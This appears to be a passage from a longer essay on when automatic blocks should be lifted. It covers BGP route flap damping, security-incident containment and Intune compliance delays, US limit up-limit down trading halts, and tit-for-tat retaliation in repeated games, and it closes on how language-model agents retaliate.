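*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists the older default settings of two large router makers. On Cisco's routers, each withdrawal adds 1,000 points to a route's score, and the score halves every 15 minutes. A block starts at 2,000 points and lifts at 750. A route that disappears three times in quick succession reaches 3,000. If it then comes back and stays, its score falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and 750 after 30, so the block lifts half an hour after the route settles.

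The exact length of the block depends on the spacing of the disappearances and the maker of the router. If the three disappearances are two minutes apart, the earlier penalties have partly decayed by the time the last one is added, and the block lasts about 28 minutes. Juniper's routers add 1,000 points for each return as well as each disappearance, so three quick disappearances and returns lead to 6,000 points and a 45-minute block.

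### Why the start and release levels differ

If the release level were also 2,000, a route with a score of 2,100 would be released after about a minute, and its next disappearance would block it again. Other routers have to process a change each time a block starts or ends, so damping could then cause the instability it is meant to prevent. With the release level at 750, a route that disappears once just after its release has a score of 1,750, which is below 2,000, so the router keeps using it, but a second quick disappearance would block it again.

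Most of the wait also comes from the gap between the score that starts a block and the lower score that lifts it. A router adds 500 points to a route's score each time the route changes its path but stays available, so five quick changes bring the score to 2,500. The score falls back below the starting level in less than five minutes, but the block lasts about 26.

Villamizar and colleagues accept that nobody can accurately predict whether a route will stay up, so they use its recent history as a guide and keep the block in place until there is "some degree of confidence" that the route has stabilised. In the terms used earlier for surrender, each quiet minute raises *s*, the probability that the condition has been met. The half-hour wait is therefore not a false hold, because release requires a quiet period, not merely a working route.

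An owner who doesn't know about the rule can make the wait longer. Suppose the owner restarts the equipment ten minutes into the half-hour block to fix the missing route, and the restart causes another withdrawal. The score has fallen to about 1,890 by then, and the withdrawal raises it to 2,890. The block now lasts another 29 minutes instead of 20.

The older defaults also limit a block to 60 minutes after the route settles, however unstable it was before. This makes damping a hold that expires by itself. Each router does its own calculation, so a lost or forgotten message can't prevent the release.

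### When one failure looks like several

The calculation is reliable only if the score is accurate. Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that a route that fails once and comes back can be blocked for up to an hour.

The cause is how routers learn that a destination is no longer reachable. When a network withdraws a route, its neighbours may still have older paths to the same destination through each other. They switch to those paths and announce them, then find that these have failed too and try others. A router further away therefore receives a series of changes from a single withdrawal.

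In Mao and colleagues' example, five networks all connect to each other, and an outside router, X, connects to just one of them. When a route is withdrawn once, X receives three new paths and then a withdrawal. X adds 500 points for each change of path and 1,000 for the withdrawal, which brings the route's score to almost 2,500, enough to start a block. When the route returns, X ignores it for at least 15 minutes. X has no other way to reach the destination, so its users lose access to a site that is working normally.

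Mao and colleagues also simulated larger groups of networks, bringing the route back 500 seconds after withdrawing it. Outside routers could use the returned route within 30 seconds without damping, but with damping the wait grew with the size of the group until it reached the 60-minute limit. In the five-network case, a route that stayed withdrawn for more than 1,600 seconds was not blocked when it returned, because its score had already decayed. An eight-minute outage could therefore lead to a longer wait after the repair than a half-hour one.

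These blocks are mistaken from the start, because the route was never unstable. The router calculates the release time correctly, but from a wrong score. The owner may also find the problem hard to trace. In the simulations, the networks inside the group could still reach the destination, and only routers attached to the outside of the group lost access to it.

The ISP Column (2007) reported that most of the update sequences that trigger damping seemed to come from "entirely normal operation" of the routing system, and described damping as largely ineffective in practice. RIPE, whose routing group advises network operators, had recommended in 2006 that they switch damping off.

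### Raising the start level

Pelsser and colleagues proposed keeping damping but raising its start level to at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. Their results table uses a week of measurements from 2010, and its last column compares the flow of route changes with the flow without damping.

| Start level | Routes blocked during the week | Route changes still getting through |
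|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 53% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 89% |

Raising the setting from 2,000 to 6,000 spares about 90% of the routes that the old default blocked, but damping then removes 19% of the changes instead of 47%. If 6,000 is the right level, the spared routes should not have been blocked. On that assumption, 90% is the nearest thing to an error rate for damping, but it covers only blocks that should not have started and doesn't measure how many should have ended sooner.

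The new levels also make the remaining blocks longer, because the release level stays at 750. A route that barely crosses a start level of 2,000 waits about 21 minutes after it settles, compared with 45 minutes at 6,000 and an hour at 12,000. This seems a reasonable trade-off when the blocked routes really are unstable, but any route still blocked by mistake stays blocked longer.

Pelsser and colleagues advised router makers not to change their defaults, because a change might disrupt networks that already relied on them. Operators therefore had to change the settings themselves, and many did not. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) reports that at least 9% of the networks measured used damping, and that about 60% of those relied on the makers' outdated defaults. The 60% figure draws on replies from almost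 50 operators.

To detect the damping, Gray and colleagues set up their own routes in seven countries. They announced and withdrew the routes every few minutes for two hours, then stopped and timed how long the routes took to reappear elsewhere. When the routes changed every minute, the delays clustered at 10, 30 and 60 minutes, probably because operators had set these as maximum block times. The 9% is a minimum, because the method could not detect networks that damp only their own customers' routes.

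This is unusually good evidence about release delay because Gray and colleagues controlled the routes and knew exactly when each one had settled. An outsider who sees a route reappear usually can't tell how long it had already been working.

The case for higher start levels has held up as the internet has grown. In *Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations*, Mosig, Bush and colleagues replayed a week of route changes from June 2020 through software that imitates the two makers' routers. In this simulation, the old defaults blocked up to 29% of routes in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, at one or more of 25 observation points. A route blocked at one point may have been usable everywhere else.

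Mosig and colleagues found that the noisiest 3% of routes caused more than half of all IPv4 changes, and suggested a start level of at least 10,000 so that damping would mostly affect those routes. With a start level of 12,000, even the noisiest routes often aren't blocked. Some change slowly but steadily, so they produce many changes over a week without building up a high score.

In March 2026, randy (2026) cited Gray and colleagues' measurement on a network operators' mailing list to support a claim that about 9% of networks use damping with the old settings. The claim is slightly wrong, because the 9% also includes networks with newer settings.

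### Containing an attack

Damping involves one measure and one score, both inside one router. Responding to a cyberattack usually requires several measures in different systems, and someone has to reverse each of them.

Suppose an employee's laptop starts contacting a server known for spreading malicious software. The company has a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps that software may carry out partly on its own. When the software detects the contact, it contains the threat by cutting the laptop off from the network, disabling the employee's account and blocking the server's address. Staff then clean the laptop, reset the password and verify that both are safe. Release means reconnecting the laptop, re-enabling the account and deciding whether to keep blocking the server's address.

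*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers a similar sequence, from discovering an incident to containing it, removing the cause and recovering. But it no longer explains how to carry out each activity, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations. A company therefore has to find a detailed release rule elsewhere or write its own.

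Nelson and colleagues also note that recovery, which used to take a day or two in most cases, now often takes weeks or months. This probably makes forgotten blocks more likely. After two months, the person who disabled an account may have changed jobs, and perhaps nobody else remembers why.

Their guidance distinguishes a worrying event from a confirmed incident, and says that telling them apart often needs further analysis. A playbook may therefore isolate a laptop before anyone knows whether it has been attacked. If the alarm turns out to be false, there is nothing to repair, and a playbook that reconnects laptops only when someone marks the repair as finished would leave this one isolated. The playbook also has to release a laptop when the analysis finds no incident.

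The amount of proof needed before lifting a measure also depends on the measure. Reconnecting an infected laptop could spread the infection, so *R*, the harm from a false release, is high. Keeping an unknown server blocked for another week may harm nobody, but disabling the payroll manager's account on payday could harm the whole staff. If all these measures were lifted together, some would last too long or end too early.

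### Where the release breaks

A common difficulty is that two rules can disable the same account for different reasons. For example, one rule may disable an employee's account because the laptop is infected, and another because of a suspicious login. If the company's directory records only "enabled" or "disabled", staff who finish cleaning the laptop may enable the account while the login is still unexplained, which is a false release.

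The directory could instead keep a list of reasons and enable the account only when the list is empty. This prevents the early release, but a single outdated reason would keep the employee out. For example, if three rules hold an account and each has an independent 5% chance of failing to release it on time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A list is still easier to correct than a single "disabled" entry because it shows which reason remains.

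Microsoft says that its Intune service, which blocked the outdated laptop in the first example, applies the most restrictive policy when two compliance policies set different values for the same requirement. An owner could install the version that one policy requires and stay blocked because the other requires a later version. The block is correct under the second policy, but if the message mentioned only the first, the owner has done everything the company asked.

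A block can also remain after the case that led to it is closed. Staff may record the case in one program and block the address in another, so marking the case "closed" does not remove the block from the firewall. The car-loan company USASF made a similar mistake when it left repossession orders open after borrowers had paid.

According to the manual for Intune, Microsoft's device-management tool, withdrawing a requirement there also does not by itself undo its effects. If an administrator removes a compliance policy from a laptop, the policy stays in force until the laptop next contacts Intune, which Microsoft describes as intended behaviour. When an administrator removes a configuration profile, which controls a device's settings, most types of setting stay in place on Android devices, and some do on Windows. To loosen a restriction, an administrator may have to retire the device and enrol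 it again.

Isolation creates a further problem, because the order to reconnect has to reach a device that is cut off. Isolation therefore usually leaves one connection open to the management server, but the order can get through only while the device is switched on and that connection works. Intune has a milder version of the problem. A laptop that is switched off or disconnected may miss a notice to check in, and it then gets the change the next time it makes contact.

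Sometimes a repair prevents a block from being lifted. A Windows laptop stores the identity it uses with Microsoft's directory in a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module. If someone resets that chip to its factory settings, the laptop can no longer synchronise with Intune until it is enrolled again. A technician who resets the chip while cleaning a laptop could therefore leave it safe but unable to report that.

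Companies could give playbooks like these to language-model agents. An agent might be better than a fixed program at noticing that a block is still in place after its case has closed, since it can read the notes in both systems. But it would have to remember each measure it had taken, possibly weeks later, and the vending-machine agents often kept poor records of much simpler matters. None of the agent tests described so far examined whether an agent that isolates a laptop later reconnects it.

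### The wait after an update

A laptop that still cannot open email the morning after an evening update may have nothing wrong with it. The laptop reports the update to Intune when it checks in, and Microsoft estimates that routine check-ins happen about every eight hours. Newly enrolled Windows devices check in much more often. The averages below assume that the laptop stays on, the update finishes at a random moment between two check-ins, and nobody requests an earlier check-in.

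| When the update finishes | Time between check-ins | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes after enrolment | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Following 2 hours | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Any later time | About 8 hours | About 4 hours |

Switching the laptop off makes the wait longer. If it last checked in at 5 p.m. and the owner installs the update at 7 p.m., the next routine check-in is due at about 1 a.m. If the owner shuts the laptop down at bedtime, it misses that check-in, and the record still shows the old version when the owner starts work the next day. An automatic reminder based on that record would ask for the same update again.

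Some checks run on their own schedule. An administrator can write a script to check something Intune does not normally cover, such as a particular program's settings. According to Patch My PC, these scripts run every eight hours, and Intune cannot use a push notification to run one sooner. Until the script runs again, Intune uses the previous result to decide whether the laptop is compliant. Patch My PC also cites a Microsoft warning that a device can take up to eight hours to show as compliant after someone fixes it.

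Owners who know how can usually shorten the wait. The "Check Status" command in Microsoft's Company Portal app evaluates the device and verifies its access. The University of Windsor's *Forcing Intune Check-in on the Device* suggests another method for cases like the first example, a "Sync" button several menus deep in the Windows settings. If the synchronisation fails because of a problem with the owner's credentials, the owner has to refresh them first.

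The administrator may not be able to see what has happened either. Microsoft warns that Intune's reports can take even longer to show a device's latest status, so an owner who calls for help after updating a laptop could be told that it is still out of date.

Eight hours is shorter than many of the delays in earlier examples, but it is harder to justify than the half-hour wait in route flap damping. Half an hour without flapping is evidence that a route has settled, whereas a laptop's version number is equally good evidence one minute after the update and eight hours later, so the wait adds nothing to *s*. The wait is probably meant to limit the load on Microsoft's servers and on the devices. Checking every 15 minutes instead of every eight hours would produce 32 times as many check-ins, nearly all of them from laptops whose status had not changed.

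Neither Microsoft's manual nor the studies of damping give a false-hold rate. The manual shows how long an updated laptop might stay blocked, but not how many do, or how many owners give up and work on another device. Calculating the rate would require knowing when each owner finished the update and when access returned. Intune's check-in record alone doesn't show when the owner finished, because it records when the laptop reported the update, not when the owner installed it.

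## Trading halts and how trading resumes

A stock exchange that halts a falling stock can't be certain that people will trade calmly again until they do. US exchanges therefore reopen the stock after a short pause and halt it again if the price moves too far. This is harder than checking a blocked laptop's Windows version, which a company can do without unblocking the laptop.

The system, called limit up-limit down, was designed after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. It started in April 2013, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, made it permanent in 2019.

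### From price band to pause

During the main trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., central data processors set a price band for each stock, and ordinary trades may not take place outside it. The band is centered on a reference price, normally the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. For stocks priced above $3, the band usually extends 5% above and below the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for the rest. The reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and each new one lasts at least 30 seconds.

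The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives an example. A large company's stock has a reference price of $25, so its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state. The band stops moving, but trading within it can continue. The limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75 or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the primary exchange, where the company lists its shares, declares a pause, and nobody may trade the stock anywhere.

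In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of limit states ended without a pause. Waiting 15 seconds before pausing trading therefore avoids most of the pauses that would occur if trading paused immediately.

### The reopening auction

Traders can still enter orders during a pause. After five minutes, the primary exchange tries to reopen the stock, usually with an auction that matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. The table continues the $25 example. Its times and auction price are invented, but the rules come from the current plan, printed in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

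| Time | What happens | Where trades can take place |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The lowest asking price reaches $23.75 and the limit state begins | $23.75 to $26.25 |
| 11:00:15 | Sellers are still offering shares at $23.75, so the exchange declares a pause | Nowhere |
| 11:05:15 | The exchange holds an auction, and orders balance at $23.00 | $23.00 only |
| Just afterwards | Normal trading resumes around the new reference price | $21.85 to $24.15 |

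The auction price can fall outside the old band, as $23.00 does here, which lets a stock settle at a new value after bad news.

Before trading can resume, buy and sell orders must balance at a price within the auction collars, which limit the reopening price. If they don't, the exchange extends the pause and tries again. The processors publish the collars and the number of extensions, so traders can see why the stock is still closed. In this case, the pause is the hold, and balancing the orders within the collars is compliance.

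A pause still in force ten minutes before the end of the trading day lasts until the closing auction. If a technical fault prevents the primary exchange from reopening a stock, other venues can resume trading without it, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. The new band is centred on the price that led to the pause, and for 30 seconds it is three times as wide as usual. In the example, it would run from $20.19 to $27.31.

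### The morning of 24 August 2015

The system came under severe strain on Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices fell sharply in Asia. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of the SEC's research note about that day. The most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 a.m. it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

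The worst was over for that fund within ten minutes, but trading halts elsewhere continued for much longer. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold stocks or other assets and whose own shares trade on an exchange. The affected products averaged just over three halts each, while about 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

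A fund's share price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because large financial firms can profit from any gap by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need to know what the holdings are worth, and that morning they often didn't. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) relies partly on its staff to open stocks on volatile days. It had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45.

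Other venues were trading those stocks in the meantime, but firms had too little reliable information to price the funds. ThinkAdvisor's *How Exchange Rules Can Ease Turbulent Markets* (2017) reports that many firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or stopped bidding. Some funds traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings.

Missing prices don't fully explain the volatility. A large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although every stock listed on Nasdaq had opened on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), an SEC staff study, compared 926 funds. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds that had lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that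 had lost the fewest. Missing prices may have caused some of that loss, so these explanations may overlap.

The strongest predictor of whether a fund paused was how closely it usually followed the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors who wanted to get out of the US market quickly may have first sold the funds that followed the index most closely.

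The late openings also affected the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all US stocks for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The official index generally used prices only from each stock's primary exchange, so it counted unopened NYSE stocks at Friday's close. It never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, although the same companies' shares had fallen by about 8% at live prices. An index using live prices would probably have triggered the breaker, so an outdated record can prevent a hold from starting as well as from ending.

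### Ten halts in an hour

InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* describes a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts. The analyst Dave Nadig said the fund traded below $50, although its holdings never fell below $71. Exchanges halted trading in the fund ten times. Between 9:30:28 and 10:30:06, it traded only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds.

A stock must spend 15 seconds in a limit state before a pause, so in the shortest bursts of trading the price must have been at the edge of its band almost as soon as trading resumed. ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, also noted that some halts came within a minute of a reopening.

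One reason was that each reopening price became the centre of the next band. If an auction with few buyers reopened a fund far below its value, the fund would soon hit the upper edge of the band as it recovered. For example, a fund worth $71 that reopens at $50 with a 5% band can rise only to $52.50 before it risks another pause. If every auction reopens it at the price where it paused, it needs seven pauses, or at least 35 minutes, to return to $71. An auction with enough buyers could reopen it at $71 in one step.

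About 60% of the trading halts on August 24, 2015 came while prices were rising from their lows, according to *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015). Many of these halts probably delayed a return to sensible prices. They resemble the mistaken blocks in route flap damping, where the router calculates correctly from a misleading score. But the exchange could not be sure at the time that the rebound was justified, because a sudden rise can also be a mistake.

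An older version of the *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (the LULD Plan) also allowed trading to resume without an auction. The primary exchange had ten minutes to reopen a stock. If it missed that deadline, other venues could start trading the stock, even though the orders that had built up on the primary exchange were still unmatched.

### What the exchanges changed

After that morning, NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* proposed longer halts to clear imbalances between buy and sell orders, a single reopening auction and common collars. The SEC approved similar changes in January 2017. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Thirteenth Amendment* (2017) explains that a pause now continues until the primary exchange reopens the stock, unless a technical fault prevents the reopening. No venue may resume trading without a price band. The exchanges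 also agreed on a standard way to extend a pause when orders don't balance.

The old rule let a stock resume trading after ten minutes whether or not its orders balanced. The new rule has no fixed time limit, so a stock is less likely to reopen before its orders balance but can stay closed for longer.

The rules for the start of the day also changed. According to an older NYSE fact sheet, when a stock opened without a trade, its first reference price was halfway between the best buying and selling prices. If buyers offered $10 and sellers wanted $90, the reference price would be $50, which might have nothing to do with the stock's value. The current plan uses the previous day's closing price instead. It also no longer doubles the width of the bands for the first 15 minutes. The wider bands had done little to prevent halts on 24 August, when 180 of the 231 funds that paused in Gerig and Murphy's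 sample first did so during those minutes.

There is little evidence that the new reopening rules worked. The SEC found that limit up-limit down as a whole effectively addressed extreme volatility, but that finding doesn't separate the effect of the reopening rules from the effects of the bands and pauses. In 2025, exchange-traded products together averaged about two pauses a day, compared with 1,058 on 24 August 2015, but an average day reveals little about how the rules would perform in a panic. The LULD Plan committee's report also doesn't count repeat pauses in the same stock, which the 2017 changes were meant to reduce.

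The exchanges, through Jarkowski (2023) in *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, also asked the SEC to narrow the band to 5% for nearly all funds. Their study had found that the less heavily traded funds, which have a 10% band, were on average slightly less volatile than the stocks of large companies. The 2026 plan keeps the 10% band for these funds.

A narrower band limits how far a fund can trade from its value in one burst, but it also slows recovery. With a 10% band, the fund that reopened at $50 would need only three pauses to reach $71, instead of seven.

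### Testing for calm by reopening

The end of a five-minute halt doesn't show that a market has calmed down. A balanced auction is better evidence because traders have named prices at which they will buy and sell. But it shows only that supply and demand matched at one moment, and the next large order could upset the balance. The exchange wants steady trading, which it can observe only after the halt ends.

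Each reopening is therefore a trial release, and some will be false releases. This is reasonable if a failed trial does little harm, and the price band helps to limit it. Suppose that without a band, reopening too early would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary halt, and that with a band it would do the same amount. By the release threshold used earlier for surrender, the band then lowers the certainty that the exchange needs to reopen trading from 90% to 50%.

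The band limits how far a stock's price can move after each reopening, but not the total movement over several reopenings. A stock that falls by 10% after each of three reopenings has lost 27%. A reopening can also put the band in the wrong place. On 24 August, an auction with few buyers could produce a price that was much too low, and the system then based the band on that price.

After a halt, a single auction on the primary exchange is a more informative test of whether trading can resume, because it brings together more of the waiting orders. It is also less risky than a full reopening, since the exchange can extend the halt if the orders don't balance, before anyone has traded at a bad price.

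Traders may also change their behaviour because they expect a halt. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell by 7%. After the 15-minute halt, a further fall of two percentage points would leave everyone unable to sell until the next day, so anyone who feared this had a reason to sell immediately. The breaker closed the market early on 4 and 7 January, and regulators suspended it after four trading days.

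Critics blamed the breaker for hastening the falls that triggered it. Prices were already dropping, so it is hard to know how much the breaker contributed. The US pause for single stocks probably creates less of a rush to sell, because a stock that reopens gets a new band around its new price and traders can expect another auction if it falls again. But a trader who expects a long series of pauses may still prefer to sell early.

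### Automatic pauses and human judgement

The main argument for a short automatic pause is that prices can collapse in seconds, before exchange staff have worked out why. A fixed rule also applies equally to every venue, and traders know when to expect the first attempt at reopening. According to the SEC notice, the pause gives them a brief chance to reconsider their orders and supply new ones. An unnecessary halt usually delays them by about five minutes.

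Staff can consider information that a price band leaves out, such as a company announcement or a fault in the data. They can also wait while they look for buyers. But waiting causes problems for other people, as the slow NYSE openings of 24 August showed. Opening quickly did not guarantee stable prices either. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell to more than 20% below their previous close soon after their opening auctions, and much of the fall happened within a very short period of ordinary trading.

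Some warning signs are too common to trigger an automatic pause. A stock is in a straddle state when its best buying price is below the band or its best selling price is above it, while the other price is inside the band. Often this only means that few people are trading. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025, so pausing a stock every time would make ordinary trading impossible. Instead, the plan lets the primary exchange declare a pause if trading in the stock also looks abnormal.

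Human judgement matters most when the automatic system itself is at fault. On 3 June 2024, faulty price-band data triggered halts in dozens of NYSE-listed stocks, although nothing unusual had happened to the companies or their shares. The five-minute pauses had no disturbance to calm, and a stock that reopened at its normal price could halt again if its next band was also wrong, so someone had to find and correct the data.

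The two approaches can be combined by letting a program start the halt and attempt the first reopening, with staff ready to intervene if that reopening fails. This suits a sudden fall, because the program can act before staff do, and staff can then investigate why a stock keeps halting. Staff would need authority to correct a bad reference price as well as to extend a pause, because a longer pause would not help a fund whose price band was stopping it from returning to its proper value.

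### Overnight trading

Exchanges did not substantively change the plan in 2025, but in 2026 they had to decide how it should work at night. Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X began overnight trading on 6 December, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026). In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) had approved temporary rules for overnight trading.

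Between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., the bands stay fixed and are much wider than during the day. For most stocks, the lower limit is 20% below the official closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. The upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. A stock that closes at $25 and last trades at $26 before 7:45 p.m. can therefore trade between $20.00 and $31.20. Low-priced stocks have a minimum range in dollars, and funds designed to multiply an index's movements have wider bands.

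A stock does not pause automatically when its price reaches the edge of the overnight band, but the primary exchange can choose to halt it, for example because traders keep placing orders outside the band. The exchange then can't reopen the stock until the overnight session ends at 4 a.m. The exchanges have decided not to hold reopening auctions overnight because they expect too few people to be trading for an auction to be efficient. If an exchange halts a stock at 10 p.m. and the problem is solved at 10:30, the rules require a false hold of five and a half hours.

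This may be the right choice while few people trade overnight. A reopening in a nearly empty market would be poor evidence that the market had calmed, and it could set a misleading price. The delay also affects little trading so far. In the second quarter of 2026, overnight trading through brokerages and investment banks made up 0.8% of the total, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026). The exchanges estimated from a private overnight venue's data that the bands would affect only about one stock or fund a night.

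However, the new hours are mainly for investors overseas, many of whom will be at work during a halt that lasts until morning in New York. As more of them use the overnight session, an unnecessary halt will do more harm, but there may also be enough orders to hold a useful auction. The exchanges plan to review the first results in 2027 and expect to propose bands that move with the market.

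## Agents that keep retaliating against each other

Two systems that punish each other may never stop, because each one's punishment keeps the other's in force. Suppose two companies' mail servers start blocking each other after a burst of junk messages, and each server is set to lift its block once the other does. Every minute, each server detects that the other is still blocking it and keeps its own block in place. The companies never exchange mail again, even though both programs are working correctly.

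Neither block is a false hold, since neither server has met the other's condition. Better detection or a more accurate record would therefore not lift either block. Each release rule is reasonable by itself, but together they create a deadlock because each server waits for the other to unblock it first.

Game theorists study such conflicts with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect.

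### How one mistake echoes

If both players cooperate in a round, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. In a single round, defecting always earns more, with 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Over many rounds, cooperating can earn more, because each player can punish the other for defecting.

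Tit-for-tat is the best-known retaliation strategy. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Once it defects, it keeps defecting until the other player cooperates, and it cooperates again one round later.

In this example both players use tit-for-tat, and player A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | Player A | Player B | Points (A, B) |
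|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

From round 2 onwards, each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Each player stops punishing as soon as the other cooperates, but each punishment is also a defection, which the other punishes in the next round.

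Only another mistake can change the pattern. If the player who is about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who is about to cooperate defects by accident, both then defect in every round and earn 1 point each, which is the mail servers' situation.

When such errors keep happening, two tit-for-tat players average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points per round in the long run, because they spend equal time in all four possible states (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997, *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*). Each player copies the other's last move, so two moves pass back and forth between them in opposite directions. Each error flips one of these moves. After enough errors, each move is as likely to be a defection as a cooperation, whatever it was at the start.

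Making errors rarer only delays the breakdown in cooperation. If each player's move goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance that both are cooperating is about 70% after 20 rounds and 32% after 100, and the long-run average payoff is still 2.25.

This calculation assumes that accidental cooperation is as common as accidental defection. If the only accidents were defections, nothing would restore cooperation, and both players would end up earning 1 point a round. Two systems would be closer to this worse case if they often mistook compliance for noncompliance but rarely made the opposite mistake.

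### Forgiveness and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but with these payoffs it leaves one in three defections unpunished. After a single mistaken defection, the players retaliate twice on average before one forgives, though about 13% of feuds last for five or more retaliations. With a 1% error rate, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round, and even with a 10% error rate they average about 2.74.

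A player can forgive at most one defection in three without making occasional cheating profitable. A player who defects once against a cooperator gains 2 points, by earning 5 instead of 3. If the other player retaliates in the next round, the defector, who has gone back to cooperating, loses 3 points. If the other player retaliates two times in three, the expected loss is 2 points, which cancels the gain.

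Forgiveness works poorly against a player who always defects. A generous player averages 0.67 points a round against a constant defector, who averages 2.33. If a tit-for-tat player faces the defector instead, both earn 1 point a round after the first. In a population where everyone plays everyone else without errors, generous players do worse than unconditional defectors unless they make up more than a third of the population. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores an isolated mistake. But a player who defects every other round would never trigger retaliation and would average 4 points a round.

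Contrite tit-for-tat avoids most of this loss by keeping track of who is at fault. Each player is in good or bad standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing can defect against an opponent in bad standing and remain in good standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not.

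If a contrite player A defects by mistake, A cooperates in the next round while B retaliates. A does not retaliate in turn, and both cooperate from then on. A contrite player also does as well as a tit-for-tat player against someone who always defects.

Contrition fails when a player misperceives a move. Suppose A cooperates but B reads the move as a defection. B retaliates, believing this is justified, and then goes back to cooperating. A saw an unprovoked defection, so A retaliates, also believing this is justified. B takes this for a new offence, and the two take turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players do. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the same problem in human conflicts, where neither side will apologise because each thinks the other owes it an apology.

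A shared record of each player's standing would prevent this retaliation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes standing as public information that contrite tit-for-tat requires. Agents from two different companies may have no such record, or each may keep its own.

Another rule, Pavlov, needs no record of fault. A Pavlov player cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After either kind of mistake, two Pavlov players both defect once and then resume cooperating. But Pavlov cooperates every other round with a player who always defects.

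| Rule, when both players use it | After an accidental defection | After a misread move | Average points against someone who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Feud continues | Feud continues | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Ends after two retaliations on average | Ends after two retaliations on average | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Ends after one retaliation | Feud continues | 1.00 |
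| Pavlov | Ends after both defect once | Ends after both defect once | 0.50 |

The best rule also depends on how others behave. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generous tit-for-tat is highly effective against players that have not adapted to errors, and contrite tit-for-tat is even better against players that have. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated 100 populations that began with only unconditional defectors and had a slightly higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over 79 of them. The simulations included accidental moves but no misread ones, which favoured contrite tit-for-tat.

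The choice between contrition and forgiveness depends on which error an automated system is more likely to make. A program that sometimes sends the wrong command, and can tell from its own log that it did, can use contrition. One that misjudges the other side can't correct for a mistake it hasn't detected, so it needs some forgiveness and some protection against rivals that never stop.

### Language models in repeated games

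A language-model agent doesn't follow any of these rules unless someone gives it one. Several measurements of how such agents retaliate look more like tit-for-tat than its more forgiving variants. In *CoopEval* (2026), models defected 80% to 100% of the time against players that had defected in the previous round. With the payoffs above, generous tit-for-tat would defect 67% of the time in that situation.

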